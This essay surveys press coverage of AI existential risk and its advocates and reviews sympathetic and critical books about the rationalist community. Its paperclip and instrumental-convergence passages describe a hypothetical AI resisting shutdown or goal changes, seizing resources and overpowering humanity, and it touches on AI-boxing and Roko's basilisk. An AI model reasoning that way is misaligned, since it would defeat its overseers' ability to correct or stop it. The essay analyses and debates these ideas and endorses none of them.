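# How journalists have covered AI existential risk and the people who warn of it

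## Who are the AI safety advocates, and when did journalists start writing about them?

AI safety advocates are people who argue in public that advanced artificial intelligence could be catastrophic and that it should be made safe, slowed down or stopped. They worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. In the 2000s, people discussed the subject mainly on a few blogs and mailing lists, at a small nonprofit in California and at an institute at Oxford. By 2023, the heads of leading AI companies had signed a statement about it. Journalists have covered the advocates for most of that time, variously treating the story as one about a scientific dispute, a sect or a sales campaign.

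### The people

The movement's founding figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who never attended college. In 2000 he set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, hoping to build a superintelligence, an AI that exceeds humans at practically every mental task. He soon became more concerned with what such a machine might do and turned the institute's attention to the danger, according to *More Was Possible*, Collier's 2025 review of Yudkowsky's latest book. The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

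Yudkowsky also gathered a readership. Han, in *Rat Traps*, a 2024 essay on the community's writing, traces it to the comments section of a group blog about cognitive biases, from which Yudkowsky spun off the forum LessWrong in 2009. His essays there, which readers call the Sequences, run from probability and quantum physics to how to change one's mind. The people who grew up around them are the rationalist community, or rationalists: they want to reason better, and many of them worry about AI. Outsiders often take them for libertarians. In a 2024 survey of readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, which Han treats as the nearest thing to a census, about 20% chose that label, against 35% for "liberal" and 30% for "social democratic". (Readers of one blog are only a rough stand-in for a community with no membership list.)

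Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, turned the worry into an academic argument. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) argued that on many theories of value even a small cut in existential risk is enormously valuable. For example, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save an expected 8,000 lives among the eight billion people now alive. If future generations are counted too, the number has no obvious upper limit.

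Calculations like this one appeal to effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. The movement overlaps with the rationalists, though many effective altruists care mainly about malaria or factory farming. It matters here partly because it helps fund AI safety. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, and Elon Musk as key funders of the field.

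AI safety advocates disagree more than their shared label suggests. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, believe that building a superintelligence would lead to extinction by default and that the only hope is not to build one. According to Collier, most other AI safety researchers think there is still useful work to do on today's systems, and MIRI has grown isolated from them. Yudkowsky founded the field but is one of its outliers, so reporters who present him as its voice can mislead readers about what most researchers think. Opponents call the whole group "doomers", mostly as an insult.

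Some of the sharpest opponents stress the harms AI does now. Timnit Gebru is among the most prominent. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (Reynolds, 2023) introduces her as a leading researcher on bias in AI. She and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for the ideologies they say drive the race to superintelligence. Journalists have also argued for attention to present harms. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) objected that a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption leaves out data centers and war machines.

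### The argument, in one example

The best-known version of the advocates' argument involves paperclips. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, so that its top goal is to make paperclips. Without any malice, it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

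In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because intelligence and goals can vary independently, like movement along two lines at right angles. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which does not determine what one is trying to achieve. The thesis answers the objection that a machine so clever would see that making paperclips is a stupid goal. Greater intelligence would improve the machine's plans for making paperclips without necessarily changing the goal.

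Parts of those plans are predictable. The machine would make fewer paperclips if the engineers switched it off or rewrote its goal, so it has a reason to stop them from doing either. It could make more paperclips with more metal, energy and computing power. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate steps, such as surviving and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, whether that is making paperclips or calculating digits of pi. Humans are in the way because they might interfere and because they are made of matter the machine could use. The rationalists have a stock line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you but has other uses for your atoms, and the British journalist Tom Chivers took the title of his book about them from it.

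Setting a quota does not obviously help. In a footnote, Bostrom considers a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep collecting resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that they met the specification. It would stop only if checking had a drawback or it had a better use for its time.

The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible and doesn't settle what engineers are likely to build, although Bostrom thinks a simple goal like counting grains of sand would be easier to build in than human values. The point about resources is also weaker when a machine faces rivals of similar power, a case that Bostrom admits nobody fully understands. So the paperclip story also depends on one system becoming far more powerful than any rival.

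MIRI's account relies on an intelligence explosion, in which an AI that is good at AI research improves itself, the improved version does the same work faster, and the loop continues until one system outstrips all of humanity. Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself, says this is probably the most controversial premise among people who share that worry. She argues that if progress is gradual, people will get more than one try at alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. She also points out that current models learn from human writing, which is some evidence against their goals being wholly alien. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay that his argument does not depend on rapid progress. Collier disagrees, and much of the case for expecting AI to kill everyone, rather than only thinking it could go badly, seems to depend on which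 of them is right.

Despite his paperclip example, Bostrom ended the 2003 paper by recommending that people build superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible. He thought it could help against other dangers, such as weapons made with nanotechnology.

### From curiosity to front-rank news

Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched the Nexis news database for articles that mention both AI and "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a marked rise from around 2017. About 200 were in British newspapers, the earliest from 2007. The search probably undercounts early coverage, because reporters then tended to write about "the singularity", the supposed moment when technology changes human life beyond recognition.

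Before 2014, most coverage treated the subject as a curiosity. For The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds*, a reporter went to the 2010 Singularity Summit in San Francisco and attended a reception in an apartment lent by the billionaire Peter Thiel, a backer of Yudkowsky's institute. The institute's president told guests that either robots would kill them and everyone they loved, or they would live forever. Demis Hassabis, then a 34-year-old neuroscientist, found the singularity "a bit Californian" and thought any danger was far off. Two years later, the New York Observer put the rationalists on its cover with *Faith, Hope, and Singularity*, and reported that Thiel's foundation had given the institute at least $1.1 million. The LessWrong member who shared the article was surprised to see it, because they knew of little earlier coverage, and did not recognise the community in it. A few writers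 covered the ideas in more depth. For *Omens*, a 2013 feature in the magazine Aeon, Andersen spent a week with Bostrom in Oxford and wrote thousands of words on the reasoning.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and journalists covering AI risk quoted famous scientists. In December of that year, the BBC asked Stephen Hawking about his new communication system, and he replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". BBC News built its story, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, around that line. Musk called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Editors illustrated stories with images from *The Terminator*, the film series in which a military computer network attacks humanity. Tabloids had already nicknamed a new Cambridge research centre on existential risk the centre for "Terminator studies".

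Some of the angriest complaints about alarmist coverage came from other journalists. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused reporters of lying about a mild letter on research priorities from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. CNET and the BBC had run alarming stories about the letter without quoting anyone who had worked on it. Then Elon Musk gave $10 million for research that the institute would oversee, and the magazine added a note conceding that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

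MIT Technology Review published a similar dispute the next year. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had used a survey to argue that experts saw no threat. Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he had asked only when superintelligence would arrive. Of his respondents, 67.5% had said it would take more than 25 years. Russell, a computer scientist who took the survey, had given that answer and was still worried. Etzioni stood by his data but agreed with them that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

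Coverage surged in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022, and *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) records a massive increase in AI news, including at outlets that had rarely covered the subject. In March 2023, more than a thousand academics, politicians and technologists signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training certain AI systems, and the number of signatories later passed 30,000. At the start of May, newspapers reported that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers journalists call the godfathers of AI, had left Google and was warning of existential risk.

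At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), it was only 22 words long because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it. This made the statement easy to sign and quote, but left reporters to explain how AI might cause extinction. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed, including DeepMind's Hassabis, who had found the whole thing a bit Californian thirteen years earlier. From then on, reporters could reasonably ask why people would build something they said might kill everyone.

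A lull followed, and by 2025 and early 2026 people were writing about the lull itself. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes people moving on to using AI for work, for school and for planning their children's birthday parties. That is an impression, not a finding based on a count of articles. Discussion of the risk also continued during this period, and critics reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025.

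Journalists returned to the subject in summer 2026, and much of the evidence for this comes from people complaining about it. Three attacks were published on 14 September alone. Lennard's appeared in The Intercept, and the science writer Philip Ball's appeared in The New World. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) started from an Anthropic researcher's resignation earlier that month and attacked the press for its obsession. A week later, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026), a media column for the Irish Times, complained that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

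### Sympathetic and critical coverage

Coverage is sympathetic when the writer sets out the advocates' argument in terms they would accept and treats it as possibly true. It is critical when the writer tests their claims, motives, money or conduct, or rejects the argument. Tone is a poor guide to whether coverage is sympathetic or critical, so it helps to look at what the writer has done.

The quickest way to judge the coverage is by its vocabulary. In 2012 BBC News announced the Cambridge centre under the headline *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*, wording the centre's founders probably would not have chosen. In the University of Cambridge's own article, the philosopher Huw Price compared humanity's position with that of gorillas, which are dying out because people control their environment, not because people are hostile to them. A harder test is whether readers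 could restate the argument afterwards. Andersen's readers could, because one of his interviewees explains why a machine might tear the Earth apart to make solar panels, with no more thought for people than builders give to an ant colony.

The writer's choice of whom to quote in reply also affects whether an article is critical or sympathetic. An article in which only detractors comment on the advocates is critical whatever its tone, and one that quotes nobody outside the movement is sympathetic by default.

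Some critics question the motives of people who warn about AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, reads extinction warnings as advertising for the technology's power. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. Both criticisms are fair to raise about a company executive. But they do not refute the paperclip argument, since a self-serving warning can still be correct, and they apply poorly to Yudkowsky, because he wants the companies to stop.

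A single article can mock or criticize the advocates and also take them seriously. The BBC's 2012 story has a photograph of the Terminator and ends with a joke ("Survival of the human race permitting, the centre will launch next year"). It also quotes Price on machines that are not malicious but "whose interests don't include us", which is the advocates' argument in brief. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist John Horgan says Yudkowsky's writing has "the arrogance of the autodidact" but considers this part of his charm. Collier is even harder to classify. She shares the fear of superintelligence and grants that MIRI's case makes sense on its own terms, but she calls the book incoherent and refers her readers to Yudkowsky's old blog posts.

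## What does a sympathetic book about them look like?

The main sympathetic book about AI safety advocates is by Tom Chivers, a British science writer with a philosophy degree who had worked for the Telegraph and BuzzFeed. Chivers, in *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), tries to work out whether the rationalists are right that AI could kill everyone, and describes what they are like. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Book Review* (2019), called it the first book-length examination of the modern rationalist community. (The paperback is Hachette's *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2021), and another edition has the title *The Rationalists*. They are all the same book.)

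### How Chivers came to write it

Chivers had never thought about AI risk before he reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the Telegraph in 2014. Many other reviewers made *Terminator* jokes and missed Bostrom's point that a machine might do exactly what its makers told it to, but not what they wanted. Chivers understood it, and Paul Crowley, a rationalist who worked at Google, emailed to tell him so and suggest further reading. Chivers told this story to the podcast host Spencer Greenberg in *Are you a wamb or a nerd?* (2022), where he admitted to "a horrible feeling" that his own review had carried a picture of the Terminator.

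Over the next two years Chivers read Yudkowsky's Sequences and the back catalog of Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Yudkowsky (2016) commented on the match before it ended, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, and had to add a note that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game partly invalidated his comments. Chivers remembers Yudkowsky arguing on Facebook that Go, unlike chess, takes something like intuition. Chivers wrote an article for BuzzFeed about AlphaGo as a step toward more general AI. A literary agent had been buying him lunches and telling him to write a book. After reading the article, the agent said the rationalists sounded fascinating.

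So Chivers flew to California, rented a room above a nightclub in Berkeley and asked people for interviews.

### What the rationalists let him see

Many of them didn't want to talk to Chivers. Yudkowsky refused an interview and agreed only to answer technical questions. Alexander, who has a reputation for being extremely nice, was standoffish. One senior rationalist, whom Chivers does not name, would not go on the record because he worried that AI risk would become, like IQ, the subject of angry political arguments that have little to do with the science. He also thought that "a gaggle of nerdy Californian white guys" were probably not its best advocates.

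Others were blunt. Buck Shlegeris, then a young employee of MIRI, told Chivers that a book on the topic could be good and that he was confident he could write it if he could jump into Chivers's body. The AI researcher Katja Grace noticed that Chivers had given two incompatible reasons for writing the book and asked which one he meant. Members of a London meetup spent about an hour of their ninety minutes agreeing on rules for who could speak.

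Chivers came to think the wariness was reasonable. He explained it to Greenberg in terms of decoupling, which means judging a claim apart from its associations. Someone good at decoupling might remark that the Nazi army ran its supply lines well and mean only that, but a journalist might hear praise for the Nazis. The attacks that follow seem random to the rationalists, so they learn to say nothing to reporters.

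Crowley and Alexander helped him past this. Crowley took him to meetings. When a member of the Slate Star Codex forum on Reddit warned that Chivers was planning a hatchet job, Alexander replied that he had spoken to Chivers, who seemed reasonable, and offered to bet $1,000, payable to charity, that the book would not be one. As Chivers remembers it, the forum member later conceded. Chivers knew that his access depended on a few people vouching that he would be fair.

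### The argument comes before the verdict on the people

According to Barnes & Noble's contents list, Chivers introduces the rationalists briefly, then spends 84 pages on AI, from the history of the field through the paperclip argument to whether people could keep a superintelligence in a box. About 65 pages on probability, ethics and bias follow. He does not reach "Are they a cult?" until page 197 of roughly 270. Most newspaper and magazine writers would start with the group houses. Chivers puts the argument first, which lets readers form a view of it before they know much about the rationalists' sex lives.

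Chivers builds the book around his own fear. The introduction's title is a remark by Crowley, "I don't expect your children to die of old age", which could mean either that AI will kill them or that it will help them live far longer than anyone does now. Chivers, who has two children, found that he could follow each step of the argument but could not accept the conclusion.

Near the end he takes this conflict to Anna Salamon, who ran the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches the community's reasoning techniques. She leads him through one called the internal double crux. A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's position in a disagreement. For example, if someone supports school uniforms only because they think uniforms reduce bullying, evidence about bullying could change their mind. In the internal version, the two sides of the disagreement are a person's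 own conflicting attitudes.

Chivers compares AI with climate change. He can picture his children living lives not very different from his in a warmer world, with different coastlines and famines in places he doesn't go. But he can't picture their lives after an intelligence explosion, so he can't advise them on how to live. "I'm scared for my children," he tells Salamon, and realizes he is crying.

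This is the most affecting passage in the book, and it describes an odd thing for a reporter to do. He uses the community's own technique, guided by one of its leaders, to decide what he thinks of its main claim. He learns why he resisted the conclusion, which removes one bad reason for rejecting it but isn't evidence that it is true.

### Cults, polyamory and the basilisk

Chivers rejects the charge that the rationalists are a cult. According to a reader on Goodreads, he answers it with Alexander's idea of the noncentral fallacy, the mistake of applying a damning label to something that fits it only technically. A group can have a revered founder and very long founding texts without the coercion that makes people fear cults. The point is sound, but it comes from one of the rationalists' most admired members.

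He also writes about polyamory, or having several partners with everyone's consent. It is more common among rationalists than in most places, though most rationalists don't practice it. He told Greenberg that it would have been hard to leave out because it is a real feature of the community. In the book he treats it as an arrangement that many people would be too jealous for. Reviewers mostly complain about how much space he gives it. One Goodreads reader thought the "sex cult" question was a distraction, and that Chivers should instead have asked why the conclusions rationalists reach by reasoning so often match what they already preferred.

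Roko's basilisk is harder to explain without making everyone involved look ridiculous. In science fiction, a basilisk is an idea that harms whoever thinks it, and a LessWrong member called Roko proposed this one in 2010. It involves a benevolent future superintelligence that would do enormous good. Every day that building it is delayed, people die who it could have saved, so it would want people in the past to have worked faster. It can't reach back in time, but if people today predict that it will punish anyone who knew about it and failed to help, they have a reason to help now. It would punish each of those people by creating a perfect copy of their mind and torturing the copy. On the view that a perfect copy of you is you, this is a threat against you, and reading about it is what made you a target.

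The reasoning resembles Newcomb's problem, which Chivers (2020) explained in an essay for UnHerd. A being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly offers you two boxes. One holds £1,000. The other holds £1 million if the being predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The contents are already fixed, so taking both seems to gain you £1,000. But people who take only the second box nearly always leave with £1 million, and Yudkowsky says to do the same. If an earlier prediction can give you a reason to take one box, then perhaps an AI could have a reason to carry out a threat that people predicted before the AI existed.

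There are good replies to this argument. Once the AI exists, the past is fixed, and torturing anyone would use up resources for no gain. People can also make the threat pointless by ignoring it. And there is no reason to single out this AI over other imaginable ones, including one that punishes people who did help. (Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet because the possible reward is infinite, has the same problem, because one can imagine rival gods.) Yudkowsky nevertheless deleted the post and banned the subject from the site, which helped make it famous. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a post on Freethought Blogs, describes it as basically a meme for mocking LessWrong and says it is unclear how seriously anyone took it.

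Chivers includes the basilisk largely as a case in which the media misjudged the rationalists, and his publisher promises that the book will explain why readers probably needn't worry about it. But his clear summary has also been useful to a critic of the belief. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) reproduces a piece by the programmer and video-maker Carl Brown, who quotes Chivers's explanation and then calls the belief "unhinged".

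### How far he agrees with them

Chivers ends up less worried than Yudkowsky. He writes that AI is not "definitely going to destroy humanity", but also that this is not so unlikely that people can ignore it. His phrase "a small but non-negligible probability" sums up the book's position. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted this passage in *The AI Does Not Hate You*, a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution.

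Chivers is giving the probability that people will one day look back and think that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their fellow worriers saved the world, though the phrase is easy to misread as his estimate of the risk. For that to happen, the danger must be real, people must avert it, and the rationalists must deserve the credit. The chance of a catastrophe could therefore be a good deal higher than "small".

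His figure for it is also higher. By one Goodreads reviewer's account, Chivers relied on surveys of AI researchers, which suggested roughly an 80% chance of human-level AI within a century and a 17% chance that the result would be very bad. Multiplying them gives about 14%, which is close to the odds in Russian roulette. The mathematician Hannah Fry made that comparison in her endorsement of the book. The reviewer, who knows the field, thought Chivers was too modest in deferring to a poll after spending a whole book examining the arguments. Even so, his estimate had risen a long way from its starting point below 1%.

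Despite this, Chivers doesn't give his own money to AI safety. In a 2020 interview he said he gives through GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and is happy for the money to go to malaria prevention and deworming. One of his reasons was a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging.

Chivers wondered whether people who work on AI risk were falling for something like a mugger's trick, because Bostrom's argument multiplies a small reduction in risk by an enormous number of future lives. In the trick, a man in the street asks for your wallet and promises to bring it back tomorrow with ten times as much money in it. You refuse, so he raises his offer. Suppose the wallet holds £50 and you think there is a one in a trillion chance that he will keep his word. If he promises £100 trillion, your expected return is £100, twice what you would lose. He can always promise more, so unless your trust in him shrinks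 at least as fast as his promises grow, the calculation will eventually favour handing over the wallet. Most people think this is absurd, but it is hard to say exactly which step is wrong.

One reader of the interview replied that Chivers was misusing the term "Pascal's mugging", which involves probabilities of around one in a trillion or less. Hardly anyone who works on AI safety thinks the chance of catastrophe is that low, and neither did Chivers, if his figure was 14%. The reader suggested that he was really bothered by how many steps the argument has, all of which have to hold. That is a reasonable and much more ordinary worry, but five steps that are each 80% likely still have about a 33% chance of all being true (if they are independent), which is too high to ignore when the outcome is disaster.

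The case also works without counting future generations. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, estimates that if mathematicians could lower the risk by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. The 0.1% is a supposition, and the real effect could be zero.

A version of Chivers's worry still holds if the tiny probability is the chance that *his* donation makes the difference. A gift of £100 that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would save an expected 0.008 of a life among the eight billion people now living, and that number would become large only if we also counted a great many future people. Chivers made a simpler version of this point in the same interview when he said that his money would matter to a malaria charity but not to a large research institute. This is a good reason for a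 small donor to choose bed nets, but it has no bearing on whether governments should worry about AI.

### What reviewers made of it

The warmest reviews came from people who already shared the worry or liked the community. The futurist David Wood (2019), in *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World*, called Chivers's book "friendly, fair-minded, and (occasionally) critical". Wood knew about half the material beforehand and did not change his mind about anything. Aaronson praised Chivers for judging ideas on a scale "from true to false, rather than from quirky to offensive". He also predicted the main objection, that Chivers understood the rationalists so well that people would take him for a closet rationalist.

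The most useful expert reading is Bayesian Investor's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), by Peter McCluskey, an investor who has been mostly an insider since 2012. He usually avoids books by science writers and was surprised that Chivers wrote only about things Chivers understood. Still, he often reacted with "that's close, but not quite right". For instance, Chivers calls the rationalists thorough utilitarians, but most of the leading ones judge actions by their consequences without committing to a theory as specific as utilitarianism.

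McCluskey's most serious criticism is that Chivers gives only vague hints about why other AIs could not stop one bad AI. This is a real gap because the paperclip story depends on the answer, and a reader persuaded by the book would have accepted one of the most disputed premises without seeing much of the dispute. McCluskey also doubted a proposal, reported by Chivers, for treaties requiring developers to submit their designs to outside scrutiny before switching them on. The proposal assumes a single dramatic launch, like the first atomic bomb test, but software developers might try new versions every day.

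He ended by wishing that Chivers and Yudkowsky would write a book together and called this one "a close substitute". He meant this as praise, but a skeptic could quote it against the book.

Reviewers in the general press were friendly but less absorbed. Cowen offered no verdict of his own. The extracts the publisher chose to reprint are complimentary. The Times called the book "an intellectual history of our times", and the TLS found the scene with Salamon "a resonant moment", though it noted that Chivers was following a formula Wired magazine's writers had used to chronicle Silicon Valley in the 1990s. In his Spectator review, *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?*, Steven Poole (2019) described the book as "pleasantly journalistic if rather dishevelled" and preferred a new one by Stuart Russell. Poole asked whether the rationalists were one more end-of-the-world movement,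 but said people might have to take them seriously even so, just as they should take seriously the small chance of a large asteroid strike.

Sympathetic coverage can explain a view accurately without persuading the reader. Ostap, a reviewer on Goodreads, had thought the rationalists feared that AI would develop free will and revolt. He learned from Chivers that they feared it would follow its instructions too literally, which he found even more far-fetched. He came away thinking less of the rationalists than before, but gave the book four stars out of five.

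### Did sympathy make him lenient?

Tom H., a Goodreads reviewer who says he dislikes the movement, called the book "half science reporting, half fan letter". He complained that Chivers seemed to get his criticisms of the rationalists from their own writings and always had their counterargument ready. Chivers chose his tone deliberately. He writes that it would be extremely easy to produce a book mocking the rationalists and that he doesn't want to.

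The complaint is strongest for a passage about Aaronson himself. In a comment on his blog in 2014, Aaronson wrote that as a young man he had been so frightened of women thinking him a creep that he begged a psychiatrist for drugs to castrate him chemically. He said that he was 97% on board with feminism. Chivers calls the comment "thoughtful and rather sweet" and writes that feminist bloggers picked it up "weirdly". He quotes one of them at her most scornful, then goes on to explain the thesis of Alexander's 10,000-word defence of his friend. Readers therefore get an argument from one side and insults from the other. The bloggers would hardly accept this as a statement of their case, which is the courtesy that Chivers extends to the rationalists throughout. (It is Aaronson who reproduces the passage, approvingly, in his review. He is a fine witness to how well Chivers understood the community,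 but not a neutral one.)

Chivers also chose weak critics. One interviewee calls the community a sex cult, another a money-spinning cult, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks says that no AI safety proponent has ever worked in AI. Russell, who wrote a standard textbook on AI, is a counterexample. The Goodreads reviewer who lists these remarks sides with the rationalists but still wished Chivers had found better opponents.

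Chivers also includes criticism of the community. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, an early figure in it, comparing its founders to the staff of an ambitious software project who insisted on doing everything differently because they were "creative types and full of themselves". One reader thought this the strongest criticism in the book. A 30-page part called "Dark Sides" has chapters on feminism and on the neoreactionaries, a far-right movement hostile to democracy. Some neoreactionaries had found that rationalists would debate them politely when other sites banned them. According to Aaronson, Chivers also kept confronting the people he met with objections that would have refuted their worldview if they had held up.

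So the charge that Chivers is lenient is fairer about the people than about their argument. He tends to take their side in their quarrels. On AI, he leaves out too much about rival systems, but he ends with the surveyed researchers' estimate, which is well below Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

He grew closer to the community after the book was published. In 2022 he described himself to Greenberg as a "sympathetic outsider" who translated its good ideas for everyone else. He said he now had friends in it and had felt protective when it fell out with the New York Times. This closeness came too late to influence the book, but it may have influenced what he wrote later.

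### Later views, and how the book reads in 2026

In the December 2020 UnHerd essay, Chivers again denied that the rationalists were a cult and credited them with spotting the danger of Covid-19 before the public and many scientists did. He recalled them wearing masks and stocking up while others mocked tech workers for avoiding handshakes. Being early about a virus is some evidence of good judgment under uncertainty, but it isn't much evidence about superintelligence, for which there are no infection curves to extrapolate.

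Chivers told Greenberg that he expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, within his lifetime or his children's. He allowed that it might turn out to be harmless for some unforeseen reason, or need only "a bit of fixing", but still wanted clever people working on it. In September 2023 he defended the case for concern on his own podcast, The Studies Show, answering objections from his co-host, Stuart Ritchie (2023), in *The AI apocalypse debate*. The episode's reading list includes an article by a writer who isn't worried and a Nature editorial that calls AI doomsday a distraction.

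By 2026 his estimate of 14% no longer looked bold. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes leading researchers putting the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Some people who used to be relatively calm have also become more worried. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whose switch from quantum computing helped interest Aaronson in the field, long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Gowers has changed his view less. He had always worried more about climate change, and in 2026 he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be.

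None of this proves Chivers right, because these are judgments. Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect, reaches the opposite conclusion, and the line under its headline describes extinction as "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". If Ball means that the idea came from the industry, Chivers's history is evidence against him. Members of SL4, Yudkowsky's old mailing list, were already arguing in about 2002 over whether anyone could keep a superintelligent AI in a box, more than a decade before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Ball's claim is more plausible as an explanation of why so many people now hear the story.

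## What does a critical book about them look like?

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker covers many of the same topics as Chivers but reaches a very different conclusion. He argues that superintelligence, cities on Mars and trillions of people living in space are all implausible, and that belief in them mainly serves billionaires.

Becker has a doctorate in cosmology. David Wood (2025) writes in *The most dangerous book about AI ever written* that Becker first planned to cover tech leaders' mistakes in subjects like biology, psychology and the physics of space travel. He then widened the book to include the philosophies behind those mistakes, such as longtermism, the view that people's effect on the far future is one of the most important considerations in ethics. Becker told Justin Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*,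 that the billionaires have found "almost a religious faith" that convinces them their own interests match humanity's.

Becker did a lot of reporting. He interviewed Yudkowsky and opens the book with Yudkowsky's hopes for the future. Henry Farrell (2025) relates in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* that Yudkowsky thinks anyone who imagines a future worse than "mansions with robotic servants for everyone" isn't being ambitious enough. In Oxford, Becker visited Trajan House, home to the Centre for Effective Altruism, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and several related groups, and saw its vegan cafeteria, gym and high-end furniture. He interviewed Toby Ord, a philosopher who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. He also met Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Bostrom's institute who wears a medallion for cryonics, the practice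 of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Becker explains that mainstream scientists think the freezing damages tissue beyond repair. The medallion is a memorable detail, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

### Why he doubts an intelligence explosion

Becker thinks people who expect an intelligence explosion, with AI improving itself ever faster, have misread their graphs. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who popularized the singularity, relied on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In a passage that the political scientist Dave Karpf quotes in *Book Review: "More Everything Forever"*, Becker writes that the fate of Moore's law "is the fate of all exponential trends: they end". He adds that invention only seems to be speeding up, because people remember recent inventions in more detail than old ones,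 so any list of milestones will bunch up near the present.

Becker gave Hendrix energy use as an example of growth that has to stop. If it kept growing at 3% a year, roughly its rate over the last few centuries, it would double about every 23 years and grow 19-fold in a century. By Becker's estimate, people would use up all the energy available on Earth in a couple of hundred years, the whole output of the sun a thousand years after that, and everything in the observable universe a few thousand years later.

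He also makes two arguments specifically about minds. The first is that nobody understands the brain well enough to copy it. Single neurons may do a lot of computing on their own, other kinds of brain cell seem to contribute, and brain scanning has made little progress. The second, which he made on the podcast Keen On America, is that intelligence isn't a single measurable trait. If so, it's unclear what a machine would be increasing when it made itself "more intelligent".

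Wood, the futurist who called Chivers's book friendly and fair-minded, hated this one. His review is bad-tempered, but it contains the best reply, which is that an intelligence explosion only has to pass human ability before it hits a limit. It doesn't have to go on forever, and nothing in the history of Moore's law shows that the limit is below human ability. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics clearly allows human-level thought on very little energy, and it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had already found the best possible design.

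Wood also points out that developers now train large networks on data instead of trying to copy the brain, and that these networks develop abilities nobody specified. On the lack of a single scale of intelligence, he imagines a chimpanzee reassuring the others that no single number captures all the ways humans outperform them. The chimpanzee would be right, but humans could still confine it to a zoo.

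The real disagreement is about whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it. Suppose an AI takes a year to design a successor that works twice as fast, and each later generation doubles the speed again. If each improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third about seven, and all the generations arrive within four years unless something stops the process. If each takes three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down. Becker says that new technological paradigms are getting harder to find, which is evidence for the slowdown. But his main point, that exponential growth always ends, is true in both cases and doesn't establish whether people would still be in charge when it ended.

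### Why he rejects longtermism

Becker's other main objection is to multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous future populations. By this longtermist reasoning, he says, saving a billion people today isn't as good as a "minuscule chance" of saving 10^52 people who might exist someday.

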